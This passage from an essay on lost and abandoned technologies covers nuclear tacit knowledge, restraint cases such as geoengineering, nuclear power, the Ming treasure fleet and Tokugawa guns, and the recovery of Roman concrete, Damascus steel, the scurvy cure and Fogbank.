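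Finally, a government or terrorist group might settle for a crude bomb. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that anyone with the fissile material could make a weapon using ordinary equipment. Others disagreed, and Taylor later signed a more cautious assessment that the work would need experts in several fields and would probably not go smoothly even for them. Nobody is known to have tried it, so the question remains open.

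MacKenzie and Spinardi concede enough that the reversal they describe would be temporary. After a long gap, a state that wanted nuclear weapons could not have them until it had rebuilt the skills. How long that would take is uncertain. They say that regaining a lost skill is not necessarily easier than acquiring it the first time, and the Soviet and British programmes each took longer than the American one even though they had information about the American design. But both countries also had to produce their own fissile material, so the length of their programmes does not show how much time they spent making up for missing skills.

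A delay could still matter a great deal. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows movement without preventing it. In a disarmed world with good inspectors and intelligence agencies, a few extra years might give others time to discover a secret programme and respond.

### Skills that change or move into machines

Benjamin Sims, of Los Alamos, argued in 2007 that knowledge of nuclear weapons had never belonged to a small group of designers. People in many specialties held parts of it, and it changed form after testing ended. If he is right, the death of fifty designers would do less damage than MacKenzie and Spinardi suppose. But a weapon that depends on many specialties can also fail when any one of them is lost, as happened with the production of Fogbank.

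Gusterson (2005) divides the history of the weapons laboratories into charismatic, routine and virtual periods. In the virtual period, after testing ended, new designers learned mainly from simulations. The laboratories had to interpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had been sitting in filing cabinets, and to convert old two-dimensional codes into three-dimensional ones for new computers. These tasks gave newcomers real work to practise on, and experienced designers could still help them.

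It is harder to say whether the newcomers have kept the old skill or acquired a different one. The same doubt applies to modern flint knappers, but they can see whether their tools cut. Weapons designers who never test a complete weapon have to check their calculations against data from old explosions and laboratory experiments on parts of the weapon.

Manufacturers can also build tacit skill into equipment. In the 1930s Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early machine for accelerating particles, but Dennis says that builders elsewhere often failed without one of Lawrence's students. Merle Tuve, one of the outstanding experimental physicists of the time, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his cyclotron would work. Today a company can buy a sophisticated accelerator for making computer chips. Manufacturers have also built the skill needed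 for PCR, the method of copying DNA, into equipment.

These examples count against a general rule that technologies stay as fragile as they were in their early years. But somebody still has to know how to make the machines. Users who no longer need the skill depend on a supplier, and if the supplier closed, they might be unable to do by hand what earlier technicians could.

MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that buying equipment makes a nuclear bomb easier to build. By the mid-1990s, a buyer could get a computer as fast as those the American weapons laboratories used in the early 1970s. But they argue that such purchases don't remove the need for skill. They cite Iraq, which bought plenty of suitable equipment before 1991 but was held back by a shortage of experienced people.

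### From lost knowledge to dismantled systems

Mike Bourne questioned the idea of uninvention itself in 2016. The word is odd because it suggests that invention was a single event that people could later undo. The discovery of fission, the design of the first bomb and the creation of an industry to produce more bombs happened at different times and involved different people. Any of these could survive without the others, so the question of whether people can uninvent "the bomb" may have no single answer.

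Ritchie instead uses the term "unmaking", which he applies to the whole system that produces the weapons. He draws on research into how technologies go out of use, which describes such a system as a combination of materials, skills and meanings, and he adds institutions. Materials include the factories and the plutonium. Meanings are beliefs about what the weapons are for, such as the belief that a great power ought to have them. A state could unmake its weapons complex by breaking the links between these parts, and losing tacit knowledge would be only one way to break them.

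This answers a weakness in the original argument. If designers' judgement were the only obstacle, a government that wanted the bomb back could recruit physicists and begin the ten years of training. Rearming would be much harder if the government had also closed the factories, disbanded the laboratories and lost political support for funding them. But a state that kept its nuclear power stations or submarine reactors would find rearming easier, because it would still have much of the equipment and many of the skilled people.

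Ritchie tests his account against the American weapons complex after the Cold War, which shrank but was not abolished. He admits the account is speculative, because no established nuclear-armed state has disarmed. The closest case is South Africa, whose programme was much smaller.

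## The view that a known technology can be left unused

People who hold this view can accept that knowledge is permanent. They point out that a technology affects the world only when somebody builds and uses it, and that people who know how to make a thing may still decide to do without it, as South Africa did with nuclear weapons.

Restraint means deciding not to develop or use a technology that people know or think is within reach. It counts as a reversal only if it stops somebody who wants the technology, as when voters close a country's reactors against the wishes of the companies that run them. A reactor that closed because nobody was buying its power would look the same from outside, and much of the dispute over this view is about how to distinguish the two cases.

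### Two collections of cases

Matthijs Maas, who compiled the scale of lost technologies, has also collected cases of restraint. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, he defines restraint as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment. His list of about 160 candidate cases is broader. Commenting online as MMMaas, he describes it as a survey of "historical technological delay, restraint, or post-development abandonment" and says many of the cases still need much more analysis.

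Some of the cases fit his definition well. The United States gave up plans for a cruise missile driven by a nuclear ramjet and for several space-based missile defences. Maas attributes these decisions to worries about risk and to treaty commitments. Edward Teller, a physicist who helped develop the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon with a yield of ten gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

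In other cases nobody decided to hold back. The flying shuttle came into use only in 1733, after about five thousand years of weaving, apparently because nobody had noticed that such a simple improvement was possible. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, which is closer to restraint. Maas also says that early electric cars lost ground because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring, but the weak batteries of the time may explain at least as much.

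AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, applies a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It counts a case only if somebody might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about harms that would not fall directly on them. This excludes a company that drops a product because it would lose money, and a general who rejects a weapon because it might kill his own troops. Both Maas and AI Impacts want to learn from such cases whether people could hold back dangerous AI systems.

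AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials. It also lists many plausible cases the group has not investigated, including airships, human genetic engineering and nuclear explosions for construction.

Neither collection can be used to work out how often people resist a tempting technology, because that would also require a count of the tempting technologies that people built. Maas thinks his own list is probably too short, because a weapon that nobody built gets little attention, and people later assume that it would never have worked. This is a fair point, but a hopeless project may also get onto the list because its backers later said they had chosen to stop.

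### What the three studies found

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote up the three investigated cases in 2023. The largest possible gain was from geoengineering, specifically spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. In *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering*, he estimates that the spraying would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and that by mid-century it would bring the world benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year. A single large country would gain only about $10 billion a year, because most of the benefit would go to others.

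Opponents of geoengineering mostly stopped it at the research stage. Scientists treated the subject as taboo until 2006, when the prominent atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen published on it. They had published one or two papers a year before then, and more than fifty a year by 2009. Outdoor experiments met more resistance. Researchers tried to run two after 2010, but neither had taken place by March 2023. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, governments rarely funded it, and environmental groups campaigned against each proposal.

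Rick Korzekwa summarises the studies in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* and points out that one argument against geoengineering experiments is circular. The argument is that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but nobody can show this while opponents block the experiments.

Heninger judges geoengineering to be much less risky than letting the planet warm. If he is wrong, for example about changes in rainfall, governments have given up less than he estimates. Some governments may also fear harming their own countries, and that kind of caution would not meet AI Impacts' test.

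Nuclear power provides better evidence because some countries adopted it while others refused. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had shut all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan in 2011, after the Fukushima accident. Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (AI Impacts, 2023) cites that government's claim that giving up nuclear power had cost Italy more than €50 billion, though the government wanted new reactors and so had a reason to choose a high figure.

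The United States never banned reactors, but its regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. To estimate what the country gave up, Heninger supposes that a fifth of its electricity came from nuclear power instead of coal, and that under different rules nuclear power would be $20 cheaper per megawatt-hour (MWh):

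4 billion MWh a year × 0.20 × $20 per MWh = $16 billion a year

The answer depends heavily on which fuel nuclear power replaces. Replacing natural gas would save almost no money directly, because gas was about as cheap as Heninger thinks nuclear power could have been. Cleaner air would save about 2,000 lives a year if reactors replaced gas and about 20,000 if they replaced coal.

For Germany, Heninger relies on three economists' study of the closure of half the country's nuclear plants. They estimated that each year the closures added $1.6 billion in running costs and caused $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 early deaths. The benefit to Germany from avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents was $0.2 billion a year.

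In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers an experimental vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. Heninger says in AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) that ethical concerns have slowed these trials without stopping them, and that researchers have used them for dozens of diseases. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 38,000 people offered to take part in one, but researchers did not run the first until regulators had approved several vaccines.

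Heninger estimates that challenge trials could have brought the vaccines forward by two months. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, put the cost of the pandemic to the United States at $10 trillion to $22 trillion. Heninger spreads this evenly over 25 months, which makes two months worth $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion. The same method gives 90,000 to 110,000 American lives saved, but comparing deaths before and after the vaccine gives only 20,000. He considers both figures underestimates.

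Heninger blames much of the delay on the incentives of institutional review boards, the committees that decide whether medical research is ethical. A board is blamed if it approves a trial that harms people but gets little credit if the trial produces a useful vaccine. The restraint may now be weakening. In Asimov Press' *Interview on the progress and pitfalls of human challenge trials*, Jake Eberts, who campaigns for the trials, discusses why they are becoming more common.

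### The Ming fleet

Ming China is one of the best-known examples of a state that gave up an advanced technology. Between 1405 and 1433, its court sent seven expeditions under the admiral Zheng He as far as the Persian Gulf and East Africa. According to *Admiral Zheng He's Voyages to the West Oceans* (2014), a typical voyage had more than 300 vessels and 28,000 people. The ship count may be too high, since a Professor Wu gives a range of 48 to 317 ships in UCLA's *Zheng He's Voyages of Discovery*. Even 48 ships is far more than the three Columbus had in 1492.

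The Yongle emperor ordered the first six voyages. After he died in 1424, his successor suspended further voyages, and the court sent only one last expedition, in the 1430s. The voyages were expensive and brought in more prestige than revenue. Civil officials also disliked them because palace eunuchs, including Zheng He, ran them. Mongol armies threatened the northern frontier. The government also had less use for seagoing ships because, from 1415, it moved its grain along the rebuilt Grand Canal instead of by sea.

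According to a popular story, officials also destroyed the records of the voyages so that nobody could repeat them. In the usual version, an official named Liu Daxia took the papers from the Ministry of War in the 1470s. Later writers disagree about whether he burned or hid them, and the story may not be true. Even if it is, shipwrights did not need records of voyages to build a ship.

The size of the largest vessels, the "treasure ships", is also in dispute. The official Ming history records them as 447 feet long and 183 feet wide. In *Zheng He*, a paper first published in 2005, Church (2017) tests these dimensions against stone inscriptions, first-hand accounts, court chronicles, shipyard treatises and shipwrecks. She concentrates on sources from before 1597 because other scholars have suggested that the dimensions came from a novel published that year. She also examines how scholars have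 interpreted an eleven-metre rudder post from the shipyard in Nanjing. A rudder post is weak evidence of a ship's length, because any estimate depends on an assumption about how large a rudder such a ship would carry.

Witt (2015), in *Sanbao taijian Xiyang ji tongsu yanyi*, an annotated bibliography on the novel, summarises another paper in which Church asks why scholars defended the enormous dimensions despite the evidence against them, and connects this with national pride. Christopher Wake's view is clear from the title of his article, *The Myth of Zheng He's Great Treasure Ships* (2004).

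The size of the Ming ships affects how much skill China could have lost. Shipbuilders around 1900 needed steel bracing and pumps to keep wooden hulls of about 330 feet in service. If Ming shipwrights built seaworthy hulls of 447 feet, they had an extraordinary skill that later died out. If the ships were much smaller, the court mainly gave up a fleet, and China lost less shipbuilding skill.

Chinese shipwrights went on building seagoing ships. The first Ming emperor banned private overseas trade in 1371, more than thirty years before Zheng He's first voyage, so the ban does not explain why the voyages ended. Merchants on the south-east coast evaded the ban for generations. In 1567 the court began to license private ships from a port in Fujian, and Chinese merchants were soon sailing regularly to Manila to trade silk for Spanish silver.

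After 1433 China lost the ability to send a huge state fleet across the Indian Ocean, which required shipyards, crews, supplies and a lot of money. A later emperor who wanted such a fleet would have had to pay for the shipyards, crews and supplies again, but he could have hired people who already knew how to build ocean-going ships.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from 1603 to 1868, are supposed to have made the country give up guns. Maas includes a 250-year Tokugawa firearms ban among his examples of restraint. The story comes mainly from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College.

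Guns reached Japan in 1543, when Portuguese traders took shelter on the island of Tanegashima. According to MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, the local lord bought two muskets and ordered a swordsmith to copy them. Perrin wrote that guns had beaten swords by 1575, and that the Japanese turned away from guns between 1637 and 1853, when the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with his warships. A Kirkus reviewer called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock."

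Japanese historians say that the archives do not support Perrin's account. Enomoto (2018) sets out their findings in *Giving Up the Gun?* and names David Howell among the historians outside Japan who have also refuted him. In 1588 the government ordered peasants to give up their swords, bows, spears and guns. In practice, officials were mainly concerned with who could wear a sword, because swords marked the warrior class, and they let villagers keep guns for hunting. Enomoto gives several counts of villagers' guns.

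| Place | Year | Villagers' guns |
|---|---|---|
| Major parts of the Kumamoto domain | 1634 | 1,630 |
| Major parts of the Kumamoto domain | 1641 | 2,173 |
| Matsumoto domain | 1687 | More than 1,000 (warriors had 200) |
| Villages on Shiiba mountain | 1745 | 436, among 955 households |
| Villages on Shiiba mountain | 1836 | 586 |

Villagers in Kumamoto had more guns in 1641 than in 1634, although the turn away from guns that Perrin describes falls between those years. On Shiiba mountain in 1745 there was nearly one gun for every two households. Official counts may be too low. Officials in the village of Sanbagawa counted 94 guns in 1839, then found six more in a recount. Inspectors in that period found hidden guns in 498 villages in the region around Edo, now Tokyo.

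Perrin's book is about a country giving up guns, so the thousands of guns in that country's villages are a serious problem for its argument. A text from the Nippon Foundation understates this problem when it says that specialists dismissed the book over "a few minor factual errors".

The Japanese mostly stopped shooting one another under the Tokugawa shogunate, but they still had guns and gunsmiths. For much of the period villagers used guns as farm tools, to scare or kill animals that damaged their crops, and not in conflicts with other people. The shogunate restricted the making and ownership of weapons, and soldiers had little reason to fire them during the long peace. This restraint was weakening before Perry arrived, because from the 1840s villagers worried about masterless samurai and other disorderly people and began to see guns as weapons again.

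Japan rearmed quickly in the nineteenth century. Its gunsmiths could still make matchlock muskets, but Europeans and Americans had moved on to rifles and better artillery. In 1850, engineers in the domain of Saga began building a furnace for casting iron cannon, using a Dutch manual. Their first castings failed, and success took about two years. After Perry's arrival, the shogunate and the domains also bought foreign rifles, which both sides used in the civil war of 1868–69. By 1880 the army had a rifle of Japanese design, the Murata, and in 1895 Japan won a war against China.

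The Murata rifle came 27 years after Perry's arrival. By Perrin's account, guns had beaten swords 32 years after the first muskets reached Japan. The comparison is rough, because the later technology was more complicated but the Japanese could buy finished weapons and hire foreign advisers. The later techniques were also new to Japan, so its success in learning them is not evidence about how fast people can recover a lost skill. It does suggest that a long period of restraint gives little protection once a country feels threatened.

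### What held restraint in place

The Ming court could end the voyages on its own because it owned the fleet and nobody else could afford one like it. It was much less successful at stopping private trade, since many merchants could make money by breaking the ban. Maas also finds that past restraint seems to have been easier when a single institution controlled the technology, when the public was averse to it, and when developing it was a long project with an uncertain reward and no profitable uses along the way. He thinks these conditions are missing or weaker for AI.

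The US government controlled only part of the country's cloud seeding, an attempt to make clouds produce rain. Public outcry forced the federal government to stop funding it on a large scale, but preliminary research by Zahar Koretsky, described in Maastricht University's *Pulling the plug on a technology*, found that this had little effect on small-scale cloud seeding against drought. Maas counts the end of Vietnam-era weather control as a case of abandonment, which is correct for the military programmes but not for the whole technology.

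Ming China and Tokugawa Japan also had few rivals who could take advantage of their restraint. No rival fleet forced the Ming court to keep its ships in the Indian Ocean. European traders reached the Chinese coast in the 1510s, but no European navy decisively defeated China until the Opium War of 1839–42, some four centuries after the last voyage and under a different dynasty. Japan's rulers fought no foreign wars for most of the Tokugawa period, but they realized when Perry's ships arrived that this could change. A country that refuses nuclear power risks higher bills and dirtier air but not invasion, which may be why Italy could refuse it for decades while neighbouring France relied on it.

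Restraint was also easier while demand was low. Peace reduced the need for guns in Japan, and the Grand Canal reduced the Ming government's need for seagoing ships. New demand can create pressure to loosen an old restriction. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, criticise the weakening of nuclear regulation to provide power for AI.

The taboo on geoengineering research depended on agreement among a small group of scientists, not on a ruler or law, and it broke down after one respected member ignored it. Governments have been slow to replace it with clear rules, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) describes the European Union's approach as mixed.

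### Restraint or lack of interest

Many of the technologies on these lists may have been unprofitable. If so, leaving them unused took no restraint, and the cases are weak evidence of what people would do with a technology they really wanted. Maas accepts that in some cases the people in charge thought the technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had.

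Korzekwa thinks the biggest reason to doubt the three AI Impacts studies is that a technology can be worth trillions of dollars to the world but very little to anyone able to build it. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions of dollars in extra profit by finishing their Covid-19 vaccines two months earlier. Korzekwa is less sure, because demand for vaccines was not changing quickly and a company might have sold about as many doses anyway.

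But a technology can also be unprofitable because of past restraint. Manufacturers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. Suppose that each doubling of total output cuts the cost by 20 per cent. After three doublings the cost would be 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, of its starting level. If opponents stop production before those doublings, the product will stay almost twice as expensive as it could have been. Korzekwa thinks something like this happened to nuclear power after about 1970, when regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants. The high price of a reactor today therefore does not prove that nobody would have wanted more of them.

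Official explanations do not settle the matter either. A government that cancels a failing project may say it acted on principle. Another may announce that it has given up a weapon but continue its program in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. The table lists some better evidence.

| What to look for | If people were holding back | If they were not interested |
|---|---|---|
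| Private estimates from the time | They expected to gain from the technology | They expected to gain little or to lose money |
| Similar people without the same restriction | They used the technology | They also ignored it |
| Attempts to avoid the restriction | People smuggled, lobbied or worked in secret | Nobody bothered |
| What happened after the restriction ended | Use increased quickly | Little changed |

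By these tests, Italy's rejection of nuclear power looks like restraint, because France used the same technology on a large scale and an Italian government tried to bring it back. The rapid growth in geoengineering papers after 2006 suggests that the taboo had been holding scientists back, although growing concern about climate change may also have contributed.

Merchants in Ming China smuggled goods while private trade was illegal and sailed openly once they could get a licence, so the ban had been restraining people who wanted to trade. But they had no obvious use for a treasure fleet like Zheng He's. After 1567 they sent ordinary trading ships to Manila, and there is no sign that any of them tried to build a treasure ship.

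## Whether the famous lost technologies were lost, and what recovering them took

Technologies that people later tried to recover are better evidence of loss than the Ming treasure fleet, because anyone who tries soon finds out what is missing. People have tried to recover five that appear on lists of lost technologies: Roman concrete, Damascus steel, the Royal Navy's cure for scurvy, Fogbank and the F-1 rocket engine.

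### Roman concrete

Roman builders made concrete from lime, volcanic ash and lumps of rock. They got the lime by burning limestone, which drives off carbon dioxide and leaves quicklime (calcium oxide). Ordinary lime mortar hardens by slowly taking carbon dioxide back out of the air, so it sets badly under water or deep inside a thick wall. Volcanic ash contains silica and alumina, which combine with lime and water to form a binder that hardens without air. This concrete allowed the Romans to build piers in the sea, and they also used it for the dome of the Pantheon, which is still the world's largest unreinforced concrete dome.

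It is doubtful that Roman concrete was better than anything engineers can make today. The Roman structures people admire are the ones that survived, and they contain no steel. Zhu, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Mineralized carbonates contribute to the millennial durability of Roman concrete*, studied a piece of a latrine at Hadrian's Villa, near Rome. They point out that modern concrete structures fail mainly because their steel reinforcement corrodes, and they do not claim that the Roman material would last longer under all conditions.

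It is also unclear how much people lost. According to *Experimental Characterization of Steel and Concrete as Construction Materials*, large building projects declined when the Roman Empire collapsed in the fifth century, and the knowledge gradually faded without practice and apprenticeship. But medieval masons kept burning lime and making mortar. Byzantine builders mixed theirs with crushed brick, which partly substitutes for volcanic ash, and Dutch builders later used a volcanic rock from the Rhineland in mortar for underwater work. Most of western Europe lost the practice of casting whole buildings in concrete, along with the trained crews and the supply of ash that this required.

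In 1756 the English engineer John Smeaton needed a mortar for a lighthouse on the Eddystone rocks, off Plymouth, where the sea would wash over the fresh joints. He made small balls of mortar from different limes and put them in water to see which would harden. The lime that hardened best came from limestone that contained clay. He confirmed this by dissolving samples in acid and examining the residue. Burning limestone and clay together produces compounds that set under water even without volcanic ash. Smeaton mixed this lime with Italian volcanic ash, which he could buy in England. His discovery led to the cements of the nineteenth century, including Portland cement, the usual binder in concrete today.

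Smeaton therefore solved the practical problem with a fairly short series of experiments. Builders had an equivalent of Roman concrete from then on, although they did not know exactly how the Romans had made theirs.

Researchers still disagree about exactly how the Romans made their concrete. It contains white lumps of lime about a millimetre across, known as lime clasts, which many people had put down to careless mixing. *Hot mixing* (Masic, Seymour and Maragh, 2023) proposes that they came from the way builders added the lime. The Roman architect Vitruvius wrote that builders mixed lime with water to make a paste before adding anything else. In hot mixing, builders stir quicklime into the dry ash and add the water afterwards. The quicklime gives off a great deal of heat, the concrete sets faster, and lumps of reactive lime remain inside it. If a crack later runs through a lump, water in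 the crack dissolves some of the lime and redeposits it as calcium carbonate, which seals the gap.

To test this, the team made concrete with and without quicklime, broke the samples, put the pieces back together about half a millimetre apart, and ran water through the cracks. MIT News' *Riddle solved* reports that the cracks in the hot-mixed concrete healed within two weeks, while those in the sample without quicklime never did. The American Ceramic Society adds that the researchers recorded the flow for 30 days and identified the mineral filling the crack as calcite, a crystalline form of calcium carbonate. The test is good evidence that the mechanism works in new concrete, but it could not show that Roman builders mixed their concrete this way, or that self-healing is why their buildings are still standing.

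Better evidence of what Roman builders did came from a building site at Pompeii that was in use when Vesuvius erupted in 79 CE. MIT News' *Pompeii offers insights into ancient Roman building technology* reported in December 2025 that Masic's team had found pieces of quicklime in a heap of dry ingredients there. Builders who had already turned their lime into a wet paste would have had no quicklime to put in a dry heap, so this crew was almost certainly preparing to hot-mix. But Live Science notes that it is hard to tell how widespread the method was. Masic has a commercial interest in self-healing concrete, because he founded a company that develops concrete using lessons from the Roman material, but that has little bearing on what was in the heap.

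Zhu and colleagues found similar lumps in the latrine but no direct evidence of deliberate hot mixing. Builders could have left the same lumps by accident if they burned their limestone unevenly or did not fully wet their lime. The latrine's builders also seem to have used closer to one part of lime to two of ash, rather than the one to three that Vitruvius gives.

Zhu and colleagues also think that much of the concrete's durability developed after the builders had finished. Over centuries, carbon dioxide from the air turned the remaining lime into calcite, which filled pores and small cracks. A manufacturer who followed the Roman recipe perfectly would still have to wait centuries for the concrete to become as durable.

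### Damascus steel

Damascus steel swords have a wavy pattern of pale lines on a nearly black surface. The steel came from India, where craftsmen melted iron and carbon in closed crucibles to make ingots the size of a hockey puck, which the British later called wootz. Smiths in Damascus forged the ingots into blades. *The Key Role of Impurities in Ancient Damascus Steel Blades* (Verhoeven, Pendray and Dauksch, 1998) dates the last blades of the highest quality to about 1750 and says production of even poor ones probably ended by the early nineteenth century. Verhoeven (2016), a metallurgist at Iowa State University, says nobody could make a Damascus blade after about 1850.

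The pattern on Damascus swords is real, but the swords may not deserve their reputation for being sharper and tougher than western ones. Verhoeven and colleagues measured the hardness of three genuine blades from a museum in Bern. The harder steel near the cutting edge scored between 23 and 37 on the Rockwell C scale, and the softer steel scored below 10. A modern kitchen knife usually scores above 55, so these blades were fairly soft. Three blades are too few to settle how Damascus swords performed in battle.

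People wanted the technique back. Metallurgists argued for about two hundred years over how smiths had made the blades, and several announced methods that modern bladesmiths then could not use. The metallurgists had plenty of explicit knowledge. British observers had described how Indian craftsmen made the ingots, museums held finished swords, and chemists had measured the main ingredients in the 1920s.

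Verhoeven first thought the pattern came from cooling the steel slowly, but he tried this and got no pattern. He then tested a recipe that Jeffrey Wadsworth and Oleg Sherby of Stanford University had published in 1980, and that failed too. Kiel University's *The Great Verhoeven* describes the written dispute that followed.

In 1988 Verhoeven began working with Al Pendray, a Florida blacksmith who had made hundreds of ingots in a home-made furnace. Several of Pendray's blades had the right pattern but many did not, and he could not tell why. The two men spent years checking possible causes, including the crucible, the cooling rate, the molten glass that protected the iron, and impurities such as sulphur and phosphorus.

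Pendray then noticed that he always succeeded when his mixture included Sorel iron, a foundry iron made from a Canadian ore. By the end of 1994 he had made eight melts with it, all of which produced patterned blades, while three melts without it produced none. In late 1995 the team got the pattern by adding small amounts of vanadium, chromium and titanium to pure iron, but not when they added sulphur and phosphorus instead.

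Chemical analysis pointed to vanadium, which was at least eight times as concentrated in the successful ingots. As little as 0.004 per cent, or 40 grams in a tonne of steel, was enough. Verhoeven admits he had been biased against the idea that such a small amount of anything could matter. He was also lucky, because neither he nor Pendray had known that Sorel iron contained vanadium.

In their explanation, needles of iron grow into the molten steel as it solidifies, and vanadium collects in the spaces between the needles. The vanadium becomes part of the iron carbide particles that form there and makes them harder to dissolve. A smith forging a blade heats and cools it many times. Each heating dissolves some of the carbide, but the particles containing vanadium tend to survive, so the carbide gradually gathers into bands. When the smith etches the blade with acid, the bands stay white and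 the steel between them turns dark.

Verhoeven and colleagues also analysed seven genuine blades. Six contained 40 to 270 parts per million of vanadium, but the seventh had less than 10, below the amount Pendray needed. That blade had the most manganese, which can also cause banding, so vanadium may not have been the only element that produced the pattern.

The paper concludes that only ores from certain parts of India probably had the right impurities. If so, a smith in Damascus could have followed the traditional method exactly and still produced a plain blade once the ore changed. This is a plausible account of how the art ended, but the paper does not identify the mines or show when anyone stopped using them.

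Verhoeven is describing his own success, and his team ran the tests that counted against its rivals. But Pendray made patterned blades repeatedly, and they match the old ones in composition, surface pattern and internal structure. Maas says that nobody can reliably reproduce Damascus steel, partly because the ores ran out. That looks too pessimistic, given Pendray's blades and the fact that a smith without the original ore can add the vanadium.

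The work took about ten years and little money. Verhoeven bought a second-hand power hammer for $2,000 with discretionary funds, and a steel company gave a small grant. There is no record of what the original invention cost. The first smiths had one advantage over Verhoeven, which was that their ore already contained the impurity, so they never had to find out about it.

### The cure for scurvy

Scurvy is caused by a lack of vitamin C, which the body needs to hold its tissues together. Sailors who went without fresh food for two or three months began to bleed from the gums, their old wounds reopened, and many died.

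In May 1747 James Lind, the surgeon of HMS Salisbury, chose twelve sailors with scurvy whose cases were as similar as he could find. He fed them all the same diet and gave each of six pairs a different treatment: cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water, a spiced paste, or two oranges and a lemon a day. The fruit ran out after six days. By then one of the two men who had eaten it was fit for duty, and the other was well enough to nurse the rest. The men who drank cider improved a little.

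Lind had tested the fruit on only two men, but the difference was striking. He still blamed scurvy on several things, including damp air, rather than on a missing food. He also recommended preserving the juice by heating it into a syrup. Heating destroys much of the vitamin C, so a ship's surgeon who followed this advice could easily have decided that citrus fruit did not work.

The Admiralty agreed in 1795 to issue lemon juice to the whole fleet, and scurvy nearly disappeared from it. But the navy's doctors did not know why the juice worked, and many thought its acidity was responsible. Around 1860 the navy began to replace Mediterranean lemons with limes from British colonies in the West Indies. The change seemed sensible because limes are at least as acidic as lemons. People also called both juices "lime juice".

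In 1918 researchers at the Lister Institute in London found in animal tests that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as effective against scurvy as fresh lemon juice. About 10 milligrams of vitamin C a day will prevent scurvy. The daily ration of an ounce (28 millilitres) supplied about 13 milligrams if it was fresh lemon juice, but a juice a quarter as strong would supply only about 3 milligrams. Storage and contact with copper pipes reduced the amount further.

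For years hardly anyone noticed that the juice had stopped working, because steamships had shortened voyages and most sailors reached a port with fresh food before they could fall ill.

Polar explorers still spent many months without fresh food. Scurvy crippled the sledging parties of the British Arctic expedition of 1875–76, and an official inquiry blamed the commander for sending them out without lime juice. Later expeditions took the juice and had scurvy anyway. Some doctors then decided that citrus juice had never been the cure and that the disease came from poisons in badly tinned meat. Robert Scott's first Antarctic expedition, in 1901–04, carefully inspected its tins, but the men still got scurvy. They recovered after eating fresh seal meat, which contains some vitamin C.

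Other people had effective cures throughout this time. From the 1880s, London doctors treated scurvy in bottle-fed babies with fresh milk and fruit juice. But the navy and the explorers had lost a preventive they could carry on a ship for months, and they badly wanted one.

The recovery began by accident in 1907, when two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, were studying beriberi, another disease of ships' crews. They fed guinea pigs on grain and found that the animals developed scurvy, which fresh vegetables and lemon juice prevented. Most animals make their own vitamin C, but guinea pigs, like people, have to eat it. Researchers could now use guinea pigs to test foods against scurvy in weeks. Chemists had isolated the vitamin by the early 1930s and soon learned to manufacture it.

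The navy still had every document and skilled worker it needed to prevent scurvy. Its surgeons could read Lind's book, and its suppliers could have kept buying lemons. The navy gave up the cure when it switched to limes, believing that acidity prevented scurvy and that limes were therefore just as good. When the disease returned, the same belief made it hard to see what had changed.

### Fogbank

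Fogbank is a material used in the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry on Trident missiles. Workers at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s. The production facilities closed in the 1990s, and by 2000 little was left except a small pilot plant. That year the NNSA began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed to make Fogbank again.

Fogbank is one of the clearest cases of somebody wanting a technology and being unable to have it. The NNSA had money, laboratories, and thousands of scientists and engineers, but it still had no usable Fogbank in March 2007, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the Government Accountability Office's report on the programme.

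Because the agency had kept so few records, Fogbank is a weaker test of written instructions than it would otherwise be.

In 2009 the Los Alamos laboratory published an account, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", which traced the problem to an impurity. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* sums up the article as "It's the impurity, stupid!" According to Historic Mysteries, a popular history site, the original Fogbank needed an impurity to work, but its makers had not known that the impurity mattered. The new plant's cleaning methods, which did not exist when workers first made Fogbank, removed the source of the impurity. Once the scientists understood this, they could control the material's quality better than the original makers had. A popular site is not a strong source for chemistry that remains secret, but its explanation agrees with the campaigners' short summary of the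 Los Alamos article.

GAO puts more of the blame on management. The NNSA had recognised Fogbank as one of the programme's biggest risks and had a sensible plan. The agency would open a new plant in March 2005, two years before it needed full production, and use the time to relearn the process. Meanwhile, staff would practise in the pilot plant, and scientists would look for a substitute material.

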